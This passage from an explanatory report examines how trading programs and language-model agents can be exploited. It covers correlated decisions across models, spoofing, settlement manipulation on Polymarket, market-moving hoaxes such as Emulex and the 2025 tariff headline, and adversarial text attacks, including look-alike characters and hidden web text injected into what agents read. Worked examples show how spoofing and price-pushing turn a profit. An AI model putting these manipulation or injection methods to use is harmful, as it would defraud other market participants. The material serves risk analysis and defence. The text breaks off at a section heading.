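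The published results also don't separate money the models lost to people who read their plans from money they lost to fees and bad guesses. Nof1 wrote of "real counterparties trying to outsmart them", but for bitcoin at least, trying would hardly have been worthwhile. When Claude bought its 0.62 bitcoin, Hyperliquid's outstanding bitcoin contracts totaled about 25,460 bitcoin. Pushing the price down 1.5% to reach Claude's stop would have cost vastly more than a forced sale of that size could return. By Brunnermeier and Pedersen's conditions, Alpha Arena was a poor place to look for predatory trading, so a season without apparent predation there is little evidence of how an agent with a large holding in an obscure token would fare.

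People also used the prediction market Polymarket to bet on which model would win or lose the most. *Zero alpha* forecast each model's balance from its past results and put Grok's chance of finishing last at 9%, when the market implied 1%. A $1 bet based on that estimate lost because Grok did not finish last.

### How alike the models' decisions are

A predatory trader would gain too little from one small agent to justify studying it. The potential gain is much larger if thousands of agents make the same trade, because a trader who can predict one of them can predict them all.

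The best recent evidence comes from *Test-Time Communication in Trading Agent Swarms* (Fayaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 200 agents for seven trading days in October 2026, on simulated accounts of $100,000 at live market prices. Fifty agents used each of the four models, including one group of ten per model that could not communicate with the others. All 200 received the same brief, to beat a fund that tracks 500 large American companies.

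All 50 agents that used Anthropic's Opus 5.5 bought shares in the chipmaker TSMC, 46 of them on the first day. Five of the isolated agents bought at the same price in the same second. Someone with Opus and a similar brief could probably have predicted that order before the market opened. DeepSeek and Grok were harder to predict. Five of ten isolated DeepSeek agents bought TSMC, as did two of ten isolated Grok agents. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol kept an average of 82% of their money in the index fund, which is predictable but gives an adversary little to exploit.

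Whole portfolios overlapped less than the TSMC purchases might suggest. Excluding the index fund, pairs of isolated Opus agents had on average 18% of their money in the same holdings, and pairs of isolated Grok agents had 8%. Communication raised the overlap for some models. Among Grok agents that shared a message board, it was 20% to 44%. In one Opus group, an agent posted a rule to halve its holding in a semiconductor fund if that fund lagged the market by more than 2% in a day while certain other sectors rose. All ten agents adopted the rule within a few days. An outsider who learned of it would have known what would make all ten accounts sell together. But simulated orders don't move prices, so the experiment can't show what that knowledge would have been worth.

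Other researchers have measured whether models make the same mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The correlation between two copies' errors, ρ, was 0.70, where 0 would mean unrelated errors and 1 identical ones. They converted this into an effective number of independent forecasters:

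N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With N = 10 and ρ = 0.70, this makes the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market they formed was slightly less accurate than a single copy working alone, and forty copies did no better. Errors were less correlated across four different small models, at 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

Begin and colleagues trace much of the similarity to preference training, which trains a model to give the answers people like best. This step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one pair of models that differed only in whether they had received it. Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy. The figure of 1.4 probably overstates the problem for traders, because the questions came from a test built around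 popular misconceptions, where models that learned from the same internet are especially likely to make the same mistakes.

Larger models seem to have the same problem. In a second pair of models, nearly nine times the size of the first, preference training raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. Begin and colleagues also cite a survey of more than 350 language models in which correlated errors were widespread. A single model's errors can also be predictable. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), most agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o made price forecasts whose errors depended on the forecasts themselves. Someone who knew that an agent's high forecasts tended to be too high could sell to it whenever its forecast was high.

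Kyle's model gives a rough idea of what this similarity costs. Suppose ten agents provide all the uninformed trading in a stock, each typically trades 1,000 shares, and the share's value is uncertain by $2 as before. Each agent loses about $316 a round to the insider if they trade independently, because their orders partly cancel, and $1,000 if they are identical, because nothing cancels. In general the loss is $1,000 divided by the square root of N_eff. Agents as alike as the ten Llama copies would lose about $850 each, or 2.7 times as much as independent ones, and a mixture of models as varied as the four small ones would lose about $680 each. The real effect is presumably much smaller, because orders may well be less correlated than quiz answers and today's agents are a small part of the uninformed trading in most stocks. But it grows with their share of that trading, and an owner can't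 remove it by improving their own agent, because it depends on which agents everyone else is running.

Better models may make the problem worse. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value. The remaining parts were more strongly correlated between more capable models, and whether the same company had built both models made no significant difference. This evidence is more suggestive than conclusive, because seven models make only 21 pairs and each model appears in six of them.

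Agreement among the agents does no harm, and can help, when they are right. Ross and colleagues also built a simulated market in which the true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90, and they told the agents the true value. The price stayed closer to that value as the share of language models among the traders rose. Then the researchers showed every agent the same eight comments, which claimed that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high. In a market made up entirely of language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. After seeing the comments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 began trading in the wrong direction more often than the right one.

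A trader who knew the true value could have bought from all of these agents at once, even if someone else had written the comments. An honest analyst's mistake would have created the same opportunity if every agent had read and believed it.

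## False orders and moved prices

A trader can mislead a program without writing any text, because programs also treat orders and prices as information, and anyone with enough money can briefly change both. In spoofing, the trader places orders and plans to cancel them. A trader can also move the price by actually buying or selling just before a program or a betting contract uses it. Moved prices are probably a greater danger than spoofing to agents built on language models.

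### How spoofing works

Many fast trading programs predict the next small price move from the imbalance of the order book:

I = (B − A) / (B + A)

B is the number of shares in waiting buy orders and A is the number in waiting sell orders, so I runs from −1 (only sell orders) to +1 (only buy orders). Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020) explain that traders interpret an imbalance as a change in how many investors want to buy or sell, and prices move accordingly.

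The Harbour Foods order book shown earlier held buy orders for 450 shares and sell orders for 700, an imbalance of −0.22. Suppose the 200 shares on offer at $50.05 belong to a spoofer who wants to sell them. The spoofer adds an order to buy 2,000 shares at $49.95, behind all the other bids, which raises the imbalance to (2,450 − 700) / 3,150 = +0.56. A program that buys whenever the imbalance passes 0.5 sends a market order for 300 shares. It gets 100 at $50.02 and the spoofer's 200 at $50.05. The spoofer then cancels the 2,000-share order.

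Selling the 200 shares straight to the waiting buyers would have brought in $9,994.50. The spoofer got $10,010, or $15.50 more. The program is down $22.50, like the agent that bought the same 300 shares in the earlier example. Because the gain is so small, a spoofer has to repeat the trick constantly or use much larger orders. The spoofer also risks having the false order filled. If somebody happens to sell 2,450 shares while it is standing, the spoofer ends up with 2,000 unwanted shares that cost $99,900.

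Whether the trick works depends on which orders the program counts. A program that counted only the orders at the best price on each side would have compared 150 shares with 100 both before and after the false order, so it would have done nothing.

Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang say spoofing is very hard to detect among the vast number of order updates, although authorities have successfully prosecuted many traders for it. In a talk, Cartea (2020) described a model in which a seller weighs the extra revenue from spoofing against the expected fine, and gives up spoofing if that fine is large enough.

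### Programs that read the order book

Researchers can switch a spoofer on and off in a simulated market. These markets often mix "zero intelligence" agents, which ignore the order book, with agents that use it to predict prices, as in Gu et al. (2024).

*Learning Not to Spoof* (2023) describes a market with 500 zero-intelligence agents, 500 agents that compared the price with their own estimate of value, and ten high-frequency agents that traded on order-book imbalance. Spoofing hurt the high-frequency agents, and larger false orders did more harm, up to a limit. Placing the false orders three or eight price levels deep made no difference. False orders can't directly mislead an agent that ignores the order book, but that agent also loses any true information the book contains.

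Two older studies treated order data as a target for adversarial attacks, in which an attacker calculates a small change to a model's input that produces a large error. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2020) considered a trader who tries to fool models that value assets, and limited the size of the attack to keep it cheap. In *Taking Over the Stock Market* (2020), the attacker alters market data on its way to the victim. The attacker computes a small change from known market data and adds it to data not yet seen. The study tested this attack on three prediction models, including cases where the attacker did not know how the model worked. This second attacker is much more powerful, but must first break into a system that lets them alter the victim's data feed.

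Researchers have since studied whether trading programs learn to spoof without being told to. Cartea, Chang and Garcia-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, found that a market-making algorithm learns to spoof more often when it is more tolerant of holding unsold stock. This makes sense, since a spoofer always risks having somebody accept the false order. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) covers detection and criticises an earlier approach for assuming that spoofers always place their orders optimally. A detector built on that assumption could presumably miss spoofers who place their orders badly.

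On some crypto venues, traders can withdraw an order after it has been matched. Polymarket, a prediction market, matches orders on its own system and then settles them on a blockchain. According to an article on crypto exchange MEXC's website, a June 2026 paper called "The Ghosts of Polymarket" found 1.95 million failed settlements in less than nine months. It attributed 980,133 of them to traders who deliberately cancelled after the match, for a total profit of at least $1.49 million. That is about $1.50 per cancellation, so these traders too seem to rely on many small gains.

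### Agents that look less often

A language-model agent should miss most false orders. Wang and Saxena's reference agent receives no order book, and the models in Alpha Arena made a decision only every two to three minutes. If a false order stands for five seconds and an agent reads the book once every 150 seconds, the agent has a one in 30 chance of seeing it. The spoofer then has to leave the false order standing while the agent decides and until the agent's own order arrives, and the risk that a real seller accepts the false order grows during that time.

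An agent that runs on a fixed schedule is easier to spoof, because someone who knew when it checked the market could place false orders just beforehand. In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) noticed small bursts of bitcoin trading at the end of each minute, which they think come from algorithms that react to the minute mark.

Unlike false orders, moved prices stay in the record after the trader who moved them has left. They can therefore distort indicators such as the relative strength index, which in its simplest form is 100 × gains / (gains + losses) over the last 14 periods. Suppose a stock's daily gains and losses each add up to $2.80, so the index is 50. A trader who pushes the last closing price up by 50 cents raises it to 54, which would hardly affect anyone's decision. An agent that uses three-minute prices might have gains and losses of only 28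 cents each. The same push then raises its index to 74, and many traders treat anything above 70 as a sign of an unusually fast rise. An agent that uses daily prices is therefore harder to mislead this way, but it may not reconsider a mistake until the next day.

Yan and colleagues gave language-model agents false prices more directly, by replacing the server that supplied their data. The test shows what happens when an agent receives false prices, but not how much an attacker would have to spend to produce similar prices on a real exchange.

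Under some conditions, the trades that push a price can themselves make a profit. Suppose a share price starts at $10.00 and each purchase of 100 shares permanently raises it by 10 cents, but selling 400 shares at once lowers it by only 20 cents. Each order also fills at a price 2 cents worse than the current one for every 100 shares in the order. A trader who buys 100 shares four times pays $10.02, $10.12, $10.22 and $10.32 per share, or $4,068 in all. The price is then $10.40, and selling all 400 shares in one order brings in $10.32 each, or $4,128, for a profit of $60.

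Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, put a learning program into a simulated market with this kind of price impact. It had 21 trading steps and had to end with no holdings, so it could profit on average only by moving the price. When prices were moderately volatile, the program found profitable manipulation from fairly little data, without being told how the market worked. It also beat a rival method that knew the correct formula but had to estimate its parameters from noisy data. In very volatile markets, neither method found profitable manipulation. Noise therefore protects this market as well, though the result depends on large trades moving prices less than proportionally to their size and on nobody else exploiting the pattern first.

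The simulated market had no victims with habits of their own. Tsaknaki and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a program discovered pump-and-dump trading by interacting with trend followers. Many language-model agents also follow trends, so they would be likely victims of such a program, even if its owner had asked it only to make money.

### Moving the price that decides a bet

In January 2026 a trader reportedly made about $233,000 on Polymarket by betting on the price of the cryptocurrency XRP and then moving that price. During a weekend, when trading was thin, the trader bought contracts from automated market makers. Just before settlement, the trader bought about $1 million of XRP, which pushed the price to the side the trader had bet on. Even a 1% loss on reselling the coins would have cost only about $10,000.

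Nobody has shown that the market makers' programs used language models. Conventional software seems much more likely, because a market maker in such a short-lived contract has to change its prices faster than a large model can respond.

Dai and colleagues studied whether this happens routinely in bitcoin. Polymarket's five-minute contract pays $1 if bitcoin ends the five minutes at or above its starting price, and nothing otherwise. Until August 2026 the result depended on a single price at the end, which a data service called Chainlink compiled from many exchanges. The study covers 16,073 contracts from 12 February to 8 April 2026. The researchers compared the public record of every Polymarket trade with bitcoin trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange.

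At first sight the bets look too small to justify moving bitcoin. In a typical five minutes, about 105,000 contracts changed hands on Polymarket, against $3.15 million of bitcoin on Binance. But bitcoin typically moved only 0.066% in that time, so a modest push in the last seconds could decide a close contract. After the launch, Dai and colleagues found several signs of such pushes:

- Net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds rose by about 50%, compared with the months before any of these contracts existed.
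- The jump was about 3.9 times as large when the bet was still close to even, which is when a push is most likely to matter.
- About a quarter of the final price move in those close contracts disappeared within ten seconds. A move caused by real news would normally have lasted.

Market makers on Binance also offered about 19% more bitcoin near the current price as contracts with close outcomes ended. Glosten and Milgrom's reasoning explains the increase. Someone who buys bitcoin only to win a bet has no special knowledge of its value, so selling to them carries little risk of adverse selection.

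To find the most suspicious cases, Dai and colleagues divided each contract's net order flow in its last ten seconds by its typical ten-second flow earlier on. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 contracts, as manipulated. A side with at least a 90% chance of winning at market prices ten seconds before the end lost 1% of the time in ordinary contracts, but 34% of the time when large late order flow went against it.

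That comparison alone doesn't prove intent, since a large sale lowers the price whatever the seller's motive. The obvious innocent motive is hedging, in which a market maker buys bitcoin to offset the risk of contracts it has sold. Dai and colleagues argue that a nearly decided contract barely responds to bitcoin's price, so there is almost nothing to hedge. They also point out that a market maker's risk builds up over the five minutes, but the bitcoin trades came in one burst at the end.

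They then sorted the wallets into three groups and added up their profits and losses before fees:

| Group | Wallets | Suspicious contracts | Other contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected manipulators | 821 | +$8.2 million | +$0.1 million |
| Market makers | 227 | −$0.6 million | +$3.1 million |
| Retail and other traders | 242,107 | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

Press reports have confused these totals. Heid (2026), in *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design*, gives $8.2 million as the manipulators' gross profit and $1.28 million as the net transfer from retail traders. The second figure doesn't fit the November version of the paper, which reports that retail and other traders lost $7.6 million in the suspicious contracts.

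It seems safest to read the $8.2 million as what the most successful traders won in suspicious contracts, some of them probably without manipulating anything. A wallet counted as a suspected manipulator if it traded in at least five suspicious contracts and made at least $2,000 on them overall. This rule would also include lucky gamblers, who would likewise be expected to roughly break even elsewhere. Other cut-offs give totals between $4.1 million and $10.0 million.

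The best evidence of intent came after the main study period, when Polymarket changed its settlement rule. From 14 August, the five-minute contract settled on the average price over the last 60 seconds, so a push in the last ten seconds moved the result only a sixth as much. In the 79 days before the change began, the final jump in order flow was about 3.3 times as large in close contracts as in the others. Dai and colleagues could detect no difference in the 79 days from 14 August. The disappearance of that pattern is hard to explain unless traders had been pushing the price to win bets.

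Profits almost disappeared as well. Dai and colleagues identified 921 wallets as suspected manipulators in the earlier 79 days. Those wallets made $7.4 million in suspicious contracts over that period and $8,000 in the later one. This is weaker evidence than the change in order flow, because the researchers had chosen the wallets for their past winnings, and profits that came from luck would also have fallen.

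Longer contracts also help. When only the fifteen-minute and four-hour contracts were running, order flow rose by just 7% at the closes when the fifteen-minute contract settled, and prices showed no extra reversal. In Dai and colleagues' model, each round of trading brings one order, and informed traders gradually move the price away from the level that decides the bet. If three traders in ten are informed, a last push on the price can change the outcome in half of all contracts after one round, but in only about 7% after 20 rounds. Some longer contracts are still vulnerable. The XRP trade happened before the five-minute bitcoin contract had opened, and a less traded coin on a weekend is an easier target than bitcoin.

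Automated market makers lost the money in the XRP trade but lost little in the bitcoin contracts, partly because they withdrew many of their offers as close contracts neared the end. Dai and colleagues did not separate people from programs in their groups. Some of the 242,107 retail and other wallets may have belonged to language-model agents, but the study doesn't show that any did.

An agent that traded around the clock would have been more exposed than a person who slept at night. Of the suspicious contracts, 56% fell overnight and 44% on weekends, compared with 40% and 27% of the others. At the win rates above, an agent that bought near-certain outcomes at 95 cents would gain an average of about 4 cents per contract in ordinary cases and lose about 29 cents when a large push went against it. Such pushes occurred in only 304 of the 16,073 contracts, so the agent might still have made money.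 But it could not have detected the risk from a trading record of a few dozen ordinary wins.

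## False headlines and hijacked accounts that moved markets

A false news item can move a price much further than buying or selling can, and it requires almost no money. People moved markets with false news, deliberately or by mistake, long before language models could trade, and investigators or journalists have reconstructed several cases almost minute by minute.

### Emulex: a fraud for profit

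In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old college student in California, sold short 3,000 shares of Emulex, a technology company, at an average of $80. The price then rose above $113, leaving him with a paper loss of more than $97,000. According to the SEC (2000), the American securities regulator, Jakob then posed as a representative of Emulex and emailed a fake press release to Internet Wire, a company that distributes them. The release falsely announced that the SEC was investigating Emulex's accounting, that its chief executive had resigned and that a reported profit would become a loss. The SEC and Richtmyer (2000), in *FBI nabs Emulex suspect*, both reported that Jakob had worked for Internet Wire until shortly before, which presumably helped him write a request that its staff would accept.

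Internet Wire published the release at 9:30 on the morning of 25 August. Emulex's share price collapsed only after a news service put the claims in a headline at 10:13. In the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares changed hands and the price fell from $103.94 to $43, which took $2.2 billion off the company's value. Nasdaq then halted trading because Emulex had told it that the release was false. Trading resumed later that day and the shares closed at $105.75. This was above the price just before the headline but about 6% below the previous day's $113, so the shares may not have fully recovered.

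Jakob made more than $54,000 by buying back the borrowed shares as the price fell. Minutes later Jakob bought another 3,500 shares, then sold them the following Monday for a profit of more than $186,000. So over three quarters of the gain came from the recovery, and that part depended on other people selling at a price Jakob knew was wrong.

The hoax cost investors nearly $110 million, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal, about 450 times what Jakob made. The price recovered the same day, so most of that money must have gone to other people who bought near the bottom. A sceptical trading agent could have profited the same way.

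News On 6 reported that investigators traced the release in a few hours. The FBI arrested Jakob six days after the hoax. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) reports 44 months in prison, repayment of about $353,000 including interest, and a penalty of $102,642.

### The tariff headline of April 2025

By 7 April 2025 American share prices had been falling for days because of President Trump's new tariffs. At about 8:30 that morning, a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, whether Trump would consider a 90-day pause. Hassett answered that "the president is going to decide what the president's going to decide". Czopek (2025), in *Trump official didn’t confirm a tariff pause*, traces what followed:

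- At 10:09 share prices started to climb.
- At 10:11 Hammer Capital, an X account with about 700 followers and a paid check mark, posted that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.
- At 10:13 "Walter Bloomberg", an anonymous account with 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posted the same claim.
- Around 10:14 presenters on the business channel CNBC repeated it while trying to explain the rally, and the channel then put it in an on-screen banner. Reuters published a story that credited CNBC.
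- At 10:33 CNBC reported the White House's denial.

When a false report spread that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause, the value of American shares swung by $2.4 trillion between 10:08 and 10:18, according to NPR's *How a false X post about pausing tariffs*. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose more than 7% and then lost nearly all of that gain, according to Roberts (2025), *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*.

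Prices moved before the first known post, and nobody has established where the claim came from. The person behind Hammer Capital said that trading desks had been circulating the headline since 10:09. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account told the *Wall Street Journal* that the market's movement had helped make the headline seem credible. Buying prompted by the headline therefore helped persuade the owner of at least one influential account that it was true. An agent that required agreement between two established news organisations would soon have found it between CNBC and Reuters, although neither had confirmed the claim.

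No public evidence shows that anyone planned the false headline. An exaggerated reading of a vague answer would explain it, whereas Jakob invented every claim and had already bet on the result. The headline also came partly true on 9 April, when Trump announced a 90-day delay of some tariffs for all countries except China. An agent that bought on the headline and held would probably have finished the week ahead.

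### Ten cases compared

| Case | Channel | Largest move | Time to correction | Known profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex, August 2000 | Press-release service, then news services | −59% in 16 minutes | 16 minutes after the headline | $241,000 to the hoaxer |
| United Airlines, September 2008 | Old article found in a web search | −75% in about 3 minutes | 23 minutes | None known |
| Associated Press, April 2013 | Hacked Twitter account | S&P 500 down about 1% ($136 billion) in 2 minutes | A few minutes | None known |
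| Vinci, November 2016 | Forged press release, then Bloomberg | −18% | Same afternoon | None known |
| Eli Lilly, November 2022 | Impostor's Twitter account | About −4% the next day, cause disputed | A few hours | None known |
| Pentagon image, May 2023 | Twitter accounts with paid check marks | S&P 500 down about 0.3% in minutes | Same morning | None known |
| SEC account, January 2024 | Hijacked X account | Bitcoin up over $1,000, then down over $2,000 | About 15 minutes | About $50,000 paid to one hacker |
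| Tariff pause, April 2025 | X, then CNBC and Reuters | S&P 500 up over 7% in minutes | 22 minutes after the first known post | None known |
| Papa John's, November 2025 | Paid-placement websites, then Barron's and Bloomberg | +18% | Same day | None known |
| Hormuz tanker, March 2026 | Energy secretary's own X account | US crude oil down as much as 19% | Post deleted within minutes | None known |

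The United Airlines case apparently involved no deception. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2009) describes how a 2002 story about the airline's bankruptcy reappeared, undated, on a Florida newspaper's website, where a Google program indexed it as news. An employee of a financial information company found it on 8 September 2008. The employee had searched for "united bankruptcy 2008", according to Techdirt's *United Airlines Shares Plummet 75% On Misinformation; Blame Game Begins* (2008). The employee sent a summary to Bloomberg's terminals at about 10:53, when the shares traded at $11.85. By 11:00 they had fallen as low as $3. The old article mentioned a share price of 97 cents, so a reader who compared that with the current price could have spotted the mistake.

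Some buyers evidently did spot it, or gambled on it, because the price was back at about $8 when Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07, nine minutes before Bloomberg carried the airline's denial. The shares still closed 11.2% below the previous day's price. They took about a week to return to the level that Carvalho and colleagues predicted from movements in the stock market, other airlines' shares and oil prices. The researchers tested several explanations for the delay and found no support for any of them. Shares in four other American airlines, including Delta, also fell by between 26% and 32% at their lowest that day, so an agent that owned only Delta shares would have been affected without reading anything about United.

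A stop-loss can turn such a temporary fall into a permanent loss. Suppose an agent owned 100 United shares with a stop-loss at $11. The falling price would have triggered the sale even if the agent had never read the story. In the three-minute collapse, the order might have filled at $7, raising $700 for shares that were worth $1,092 by the close.

The Vinci hoax gained credibility because professional journalists reported it. A fake press release alleging serious accounting irregularities at the French construction company reached Bloomberg's Paris office at 16:05 on 22 November 2016. Two journalists began publishing alerts about a minute later without checking anything, although the release contained several errors, according to the AMF (2019), France's market regulator. The exchange automatically halted the shares twice as they fell and once as they recovered, according to a separate AMF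 review, and they ended the day just over 4% lower. The AMF fined Bloomberg €5 million. A Paris court cut the fine to €3 million, ruling that the regulator should have considered how quickly the agency corrected itself, Bloomberg (2021) reported. Bloomberg complained that the AMF had punished a news organisation without finding the hoaxer, according to Reuters.

Two well-known Twitter cases are weaker evidence that false posts move markets than people often suppose. On 10 November 2022, someone bought a check mark, impersonated the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Lilly's shares fell about 4%, but not until the next day, when several other drug companies' shares also fell. On 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-generated picture of an explosion near the Pentagon circulated widely. The S&P 500 dipped about 0.3% and recovered within minutes.

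On 9 January 2024 hackers took over the SEC's X account and announced that the agency had approved the first American funds to hold bitcoin directly. The SEC's chair corrected this about 15 minutes later. Most traders already expected the approval, and the SEC granted it the next day. A court later sentenced one of the hackers to 14 months in prison.

The Papa John's hoax also fitted what traders expected. A private equity firm had just withdrawn a real offer of $64 a share for the pizza chain when reports appeared of a $65 offer from another firm. Hunterbrook's *$PZZA Gate* traces the story through obscure websites to ABC Money, whose name and logo resemble those of ABC News. Barron's then cited ABC Money. Another version, on a gardening blog, spread to more than 120 websites, so a program that counted sources would have rated the story well supported. When Hunterbrook published the investigation,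 its investment affiliate had bet against Papa John's shares, which gave it an interest in discrediting the rumour, but Bloomberg and Barron's later corrected their reports. Hunterbrook's *$PZZA Gate, Part 2* found people offering to place an article on ABC Money for $150 to $180. Hunterbrook could not establish who had profited, or whether the websites' operators had written the story themselves.

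The most recent large case arose from an erroneous post on an official's account, without forgery or hacking. On 10 March 2026, during the war with Iran, US energy secretary Chris Wright's X account carried a claim that the navy had escorted an oil tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. The post disappeared within minutes, and the White House said that no such escort had taken place. Bloomberg's *Wright Says He Takes ‘Full Ownership’ for Erroneous Tanker Post* (2026) quotes Wright blaming a miscommunication in the department. *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an exchange-traded oil fund lost $84 million of its market value in ten minutes. Checking the post's source would not have revealed the error to a trading agent, because the post did come from the energy secretary's account.

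Unlike shares in most of the other cases, oil did not bounce back. American crude was about 14% below the previous day's settlement price at 1:40 pm, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026), and still settled 11.9% down (Business Today, 2026). But prices had already been falling before the post (Bloomberg, *US Didn’t Escort Tanker Through Hormuz, Refuting Wright Post*, 2026), so the post caused only part of the day's loss.

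In nearly all these cases, the claim would have justified a large price move if true, and it reached traders through a channel they had reason to trust or one that looked like it. Selling on such a claim can be sensible. If a real bankruptcy would have made United's shares worthless, a trader who thought the story 30% likely to be true should have valued them at 0.7 × $11.85, or about $8.30, which made selling reasonable at $11 but not at $4.

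Timing is therefore very important when prices reverse so quickly. After the Associated Press hoax, prices fell for about two minutes and then began to recover. A program that sold within a second would have got a good price and could have bought the shares back more cheaply. One that checked the news an hour later would have found the correction along with the claim. The worst time to sell was a minute or two after the tweet, about when a slower language-model agent might have reached its decision.

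### Whether algorithms caused the moves

On 23 April 2013 hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report falsely that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Share prices fell, and many commentators blamed computers. The Week relays the view that the real cause was high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within fractions of a second.

The timing suggests that news-reading programs played a smaller role. The hackers posted the tweet at 1:07:50 pm, and the first high-frequency firms reacted about 15 seconds later, according to the market analyst Eric Hunsader in an interview with Fortune (2013). Most such programs respond to data within milliseconds, so Hunsader thinks that people made the first trades and that programs which follow prices then joined in. But the Press Herald quotes Joe Saluzzi, a trader and critic of high-speed trading,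 who thought that programs might have sold on the tweet itself, and a consultant who said that most news-reading programs just counted positive and negative words. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* points out that firms keep their algorithms secret, which makes it hard to show cause and effect.

Prices can also drop very fast because buyers withdraw, so a very fast fall doesn't prove that programs read the news. If the people bidding for Harbour Foods at $49.98 and $49.95 cancel their orders, the next seller gets a lower price even if nobody else has sold a share. Market makers have good reason to cancel after alarming news, because the risk of adverse selection rises. Hunsader estimated that 20% of the market's trading volume disappeared within 20 seconds in the 2013 crash.

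In other cases, people clearly played a large part. Jakob needed a press-release service to accept the forgery, and journalists published the Vinci alerts. United's shares reached their low about three minutes before the headline appeared on Bloomberg News, so programs that read only those headlines can't have started the fall. Google's indexing program helped revive the old article, but an employee mistook it for news. Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* relays the *Wall Street Journal*'s account that misleading headlines triggered high-frequency trading in April 2025. NPR describes traders cheering on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange at about 10:12, so people were reacting too.

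The best causal evidence comes from ordinary software mistakes rather than famous hoaxes. In *First to "Read" the News* (2018), von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa studied commercial software that scores news articles for trading programs. According to CAIA, an association of investment professionals, researchers could find articles the software had misjudged by comparing its original scores with those from a later version. This let them separate the market's response to the score from its response to the news. The wrong scores moved prices slightly, and the market quickly corrected the error. The software also made prices respond faster to news and reduced liquidity, making it harder to trade without moving the price.

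Research by Britain's financial regulator supports the idea that programs make existing falls worse. In *FCA says HFT firms exacerbate and profit from flash crashes*, Barnes reports on the regulator's study of brief crashes and rallies in large British shares between January 2014 and June 2015. High-frequency firms, and brokers trading for customers, made these moves worse, and the high-frequency firms profited from them. The study did not focus on false news.

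Trading programs therefore probably deepened several of these moves, but there is little evidence that they started any of them. None of the evidence concerns language-model agents, which can understand a sentence instead of counting its alarming words. Robinhood did not let customers connect such agents until May 2026, two months after the Hormuz post. Understanding a sentence may not help much if it is false, since three recent models sold their whole position when Wang and Saxena showed them the Emulex release.

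### Cases that nobody reports

Journalists and researchers write about hoaxes that move prices. If people planted 1,000 false stories in a year and ten of them moved a share price by more than 10%, the public record would contain roughly those ten. It would show how much damage a false story can do but almost nothing about how often one works, and an owner would need that frequency to estimate a yearly loss. The scoring mistakes that von Beschwitz and colleagues studied are useful here because they were not picked for their effect on prices, and a typical mistake had little effect.

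The same selection may make quick reversals look more common than they are. People learn that a story is false because somebody corrects it. If nobody denies a false rumour about a small company, it could affect the company's share price for weeks, and researchers would count the change as ordinary trading.

Profits are even harder to establish. The SEC could calculate Jakob's gains because investigators had identified him and his trades. Nobody has publicly identified the forger of the Vinci release, and the buyers who profited from the Papa John's rumour remain unknown. Someone who moved an obscure share by 3% with a false story, took a small profit and never tried again would probably have gone unnoticed.

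## Altered text against sentiment and stock-prediction models

The Emulex and Vinci hoaxes fooled people as well as programs. An attacker can also alter a true headline in a way that misleads programs but doesn't change how people read it. Researchers have mostly tested this on sentiment models, which are simpler than trading agents. A sentiment model takes a text and returns a label or a score, often from −1 for bad news to +1 for good news. A fixed rule then turns the label or score into an order, so the results apply only in part to trading agents. FinBERT, a small language model trained on financial text, is a common choice in finance.

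### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has changed so that a model's output changes, although a person would see no difference that matters. In text there are several ways to do this:

- **Changed words.** The attacker swaps in a near-synonym or rewrites the sentence with the same meaning.
- **Look-alike characters.** The Latin letter "a" and a Cyrillic letter look identical on a screen, but computers store them as different characters. Language models split text into familiar pieces called tokens. As *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) explains, a foreign character can turn a known word into unknown or wrong pieces.
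- **Hidden text.** A web page can contain words that a browser doesn't display. A program that reads the page's code may receive them along with the visible text. If they make a false claim, this is also a form of information injection.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, explain why rewording can work even on an accurate model. Suppose a model calls a sentence positive when its score is above zero. Let γ be the distance between the score and zero, and let η be the largest change in meaning that the attacker allows, as measured by a second language model. Let k be the most that the score can move for each unit of change in meaning. For small changes, rewording can reverse the label if:

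γ < ηk

If γ is 0.4 and η is 0.1, the label is safe when k is 3 and vulnerable when k is 5. A model's accuracy on ordinary sentences is little help in estimating k, because k depends on the most damaging rewording, which ordinary writers have no reason to choose. The formula treats wording as if it could vary smoothly, but an attacker has to search through actual sentences and may not find one that works. A failed search doesn't prove that no such sentence exists.

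### Reworded tweets and sentences

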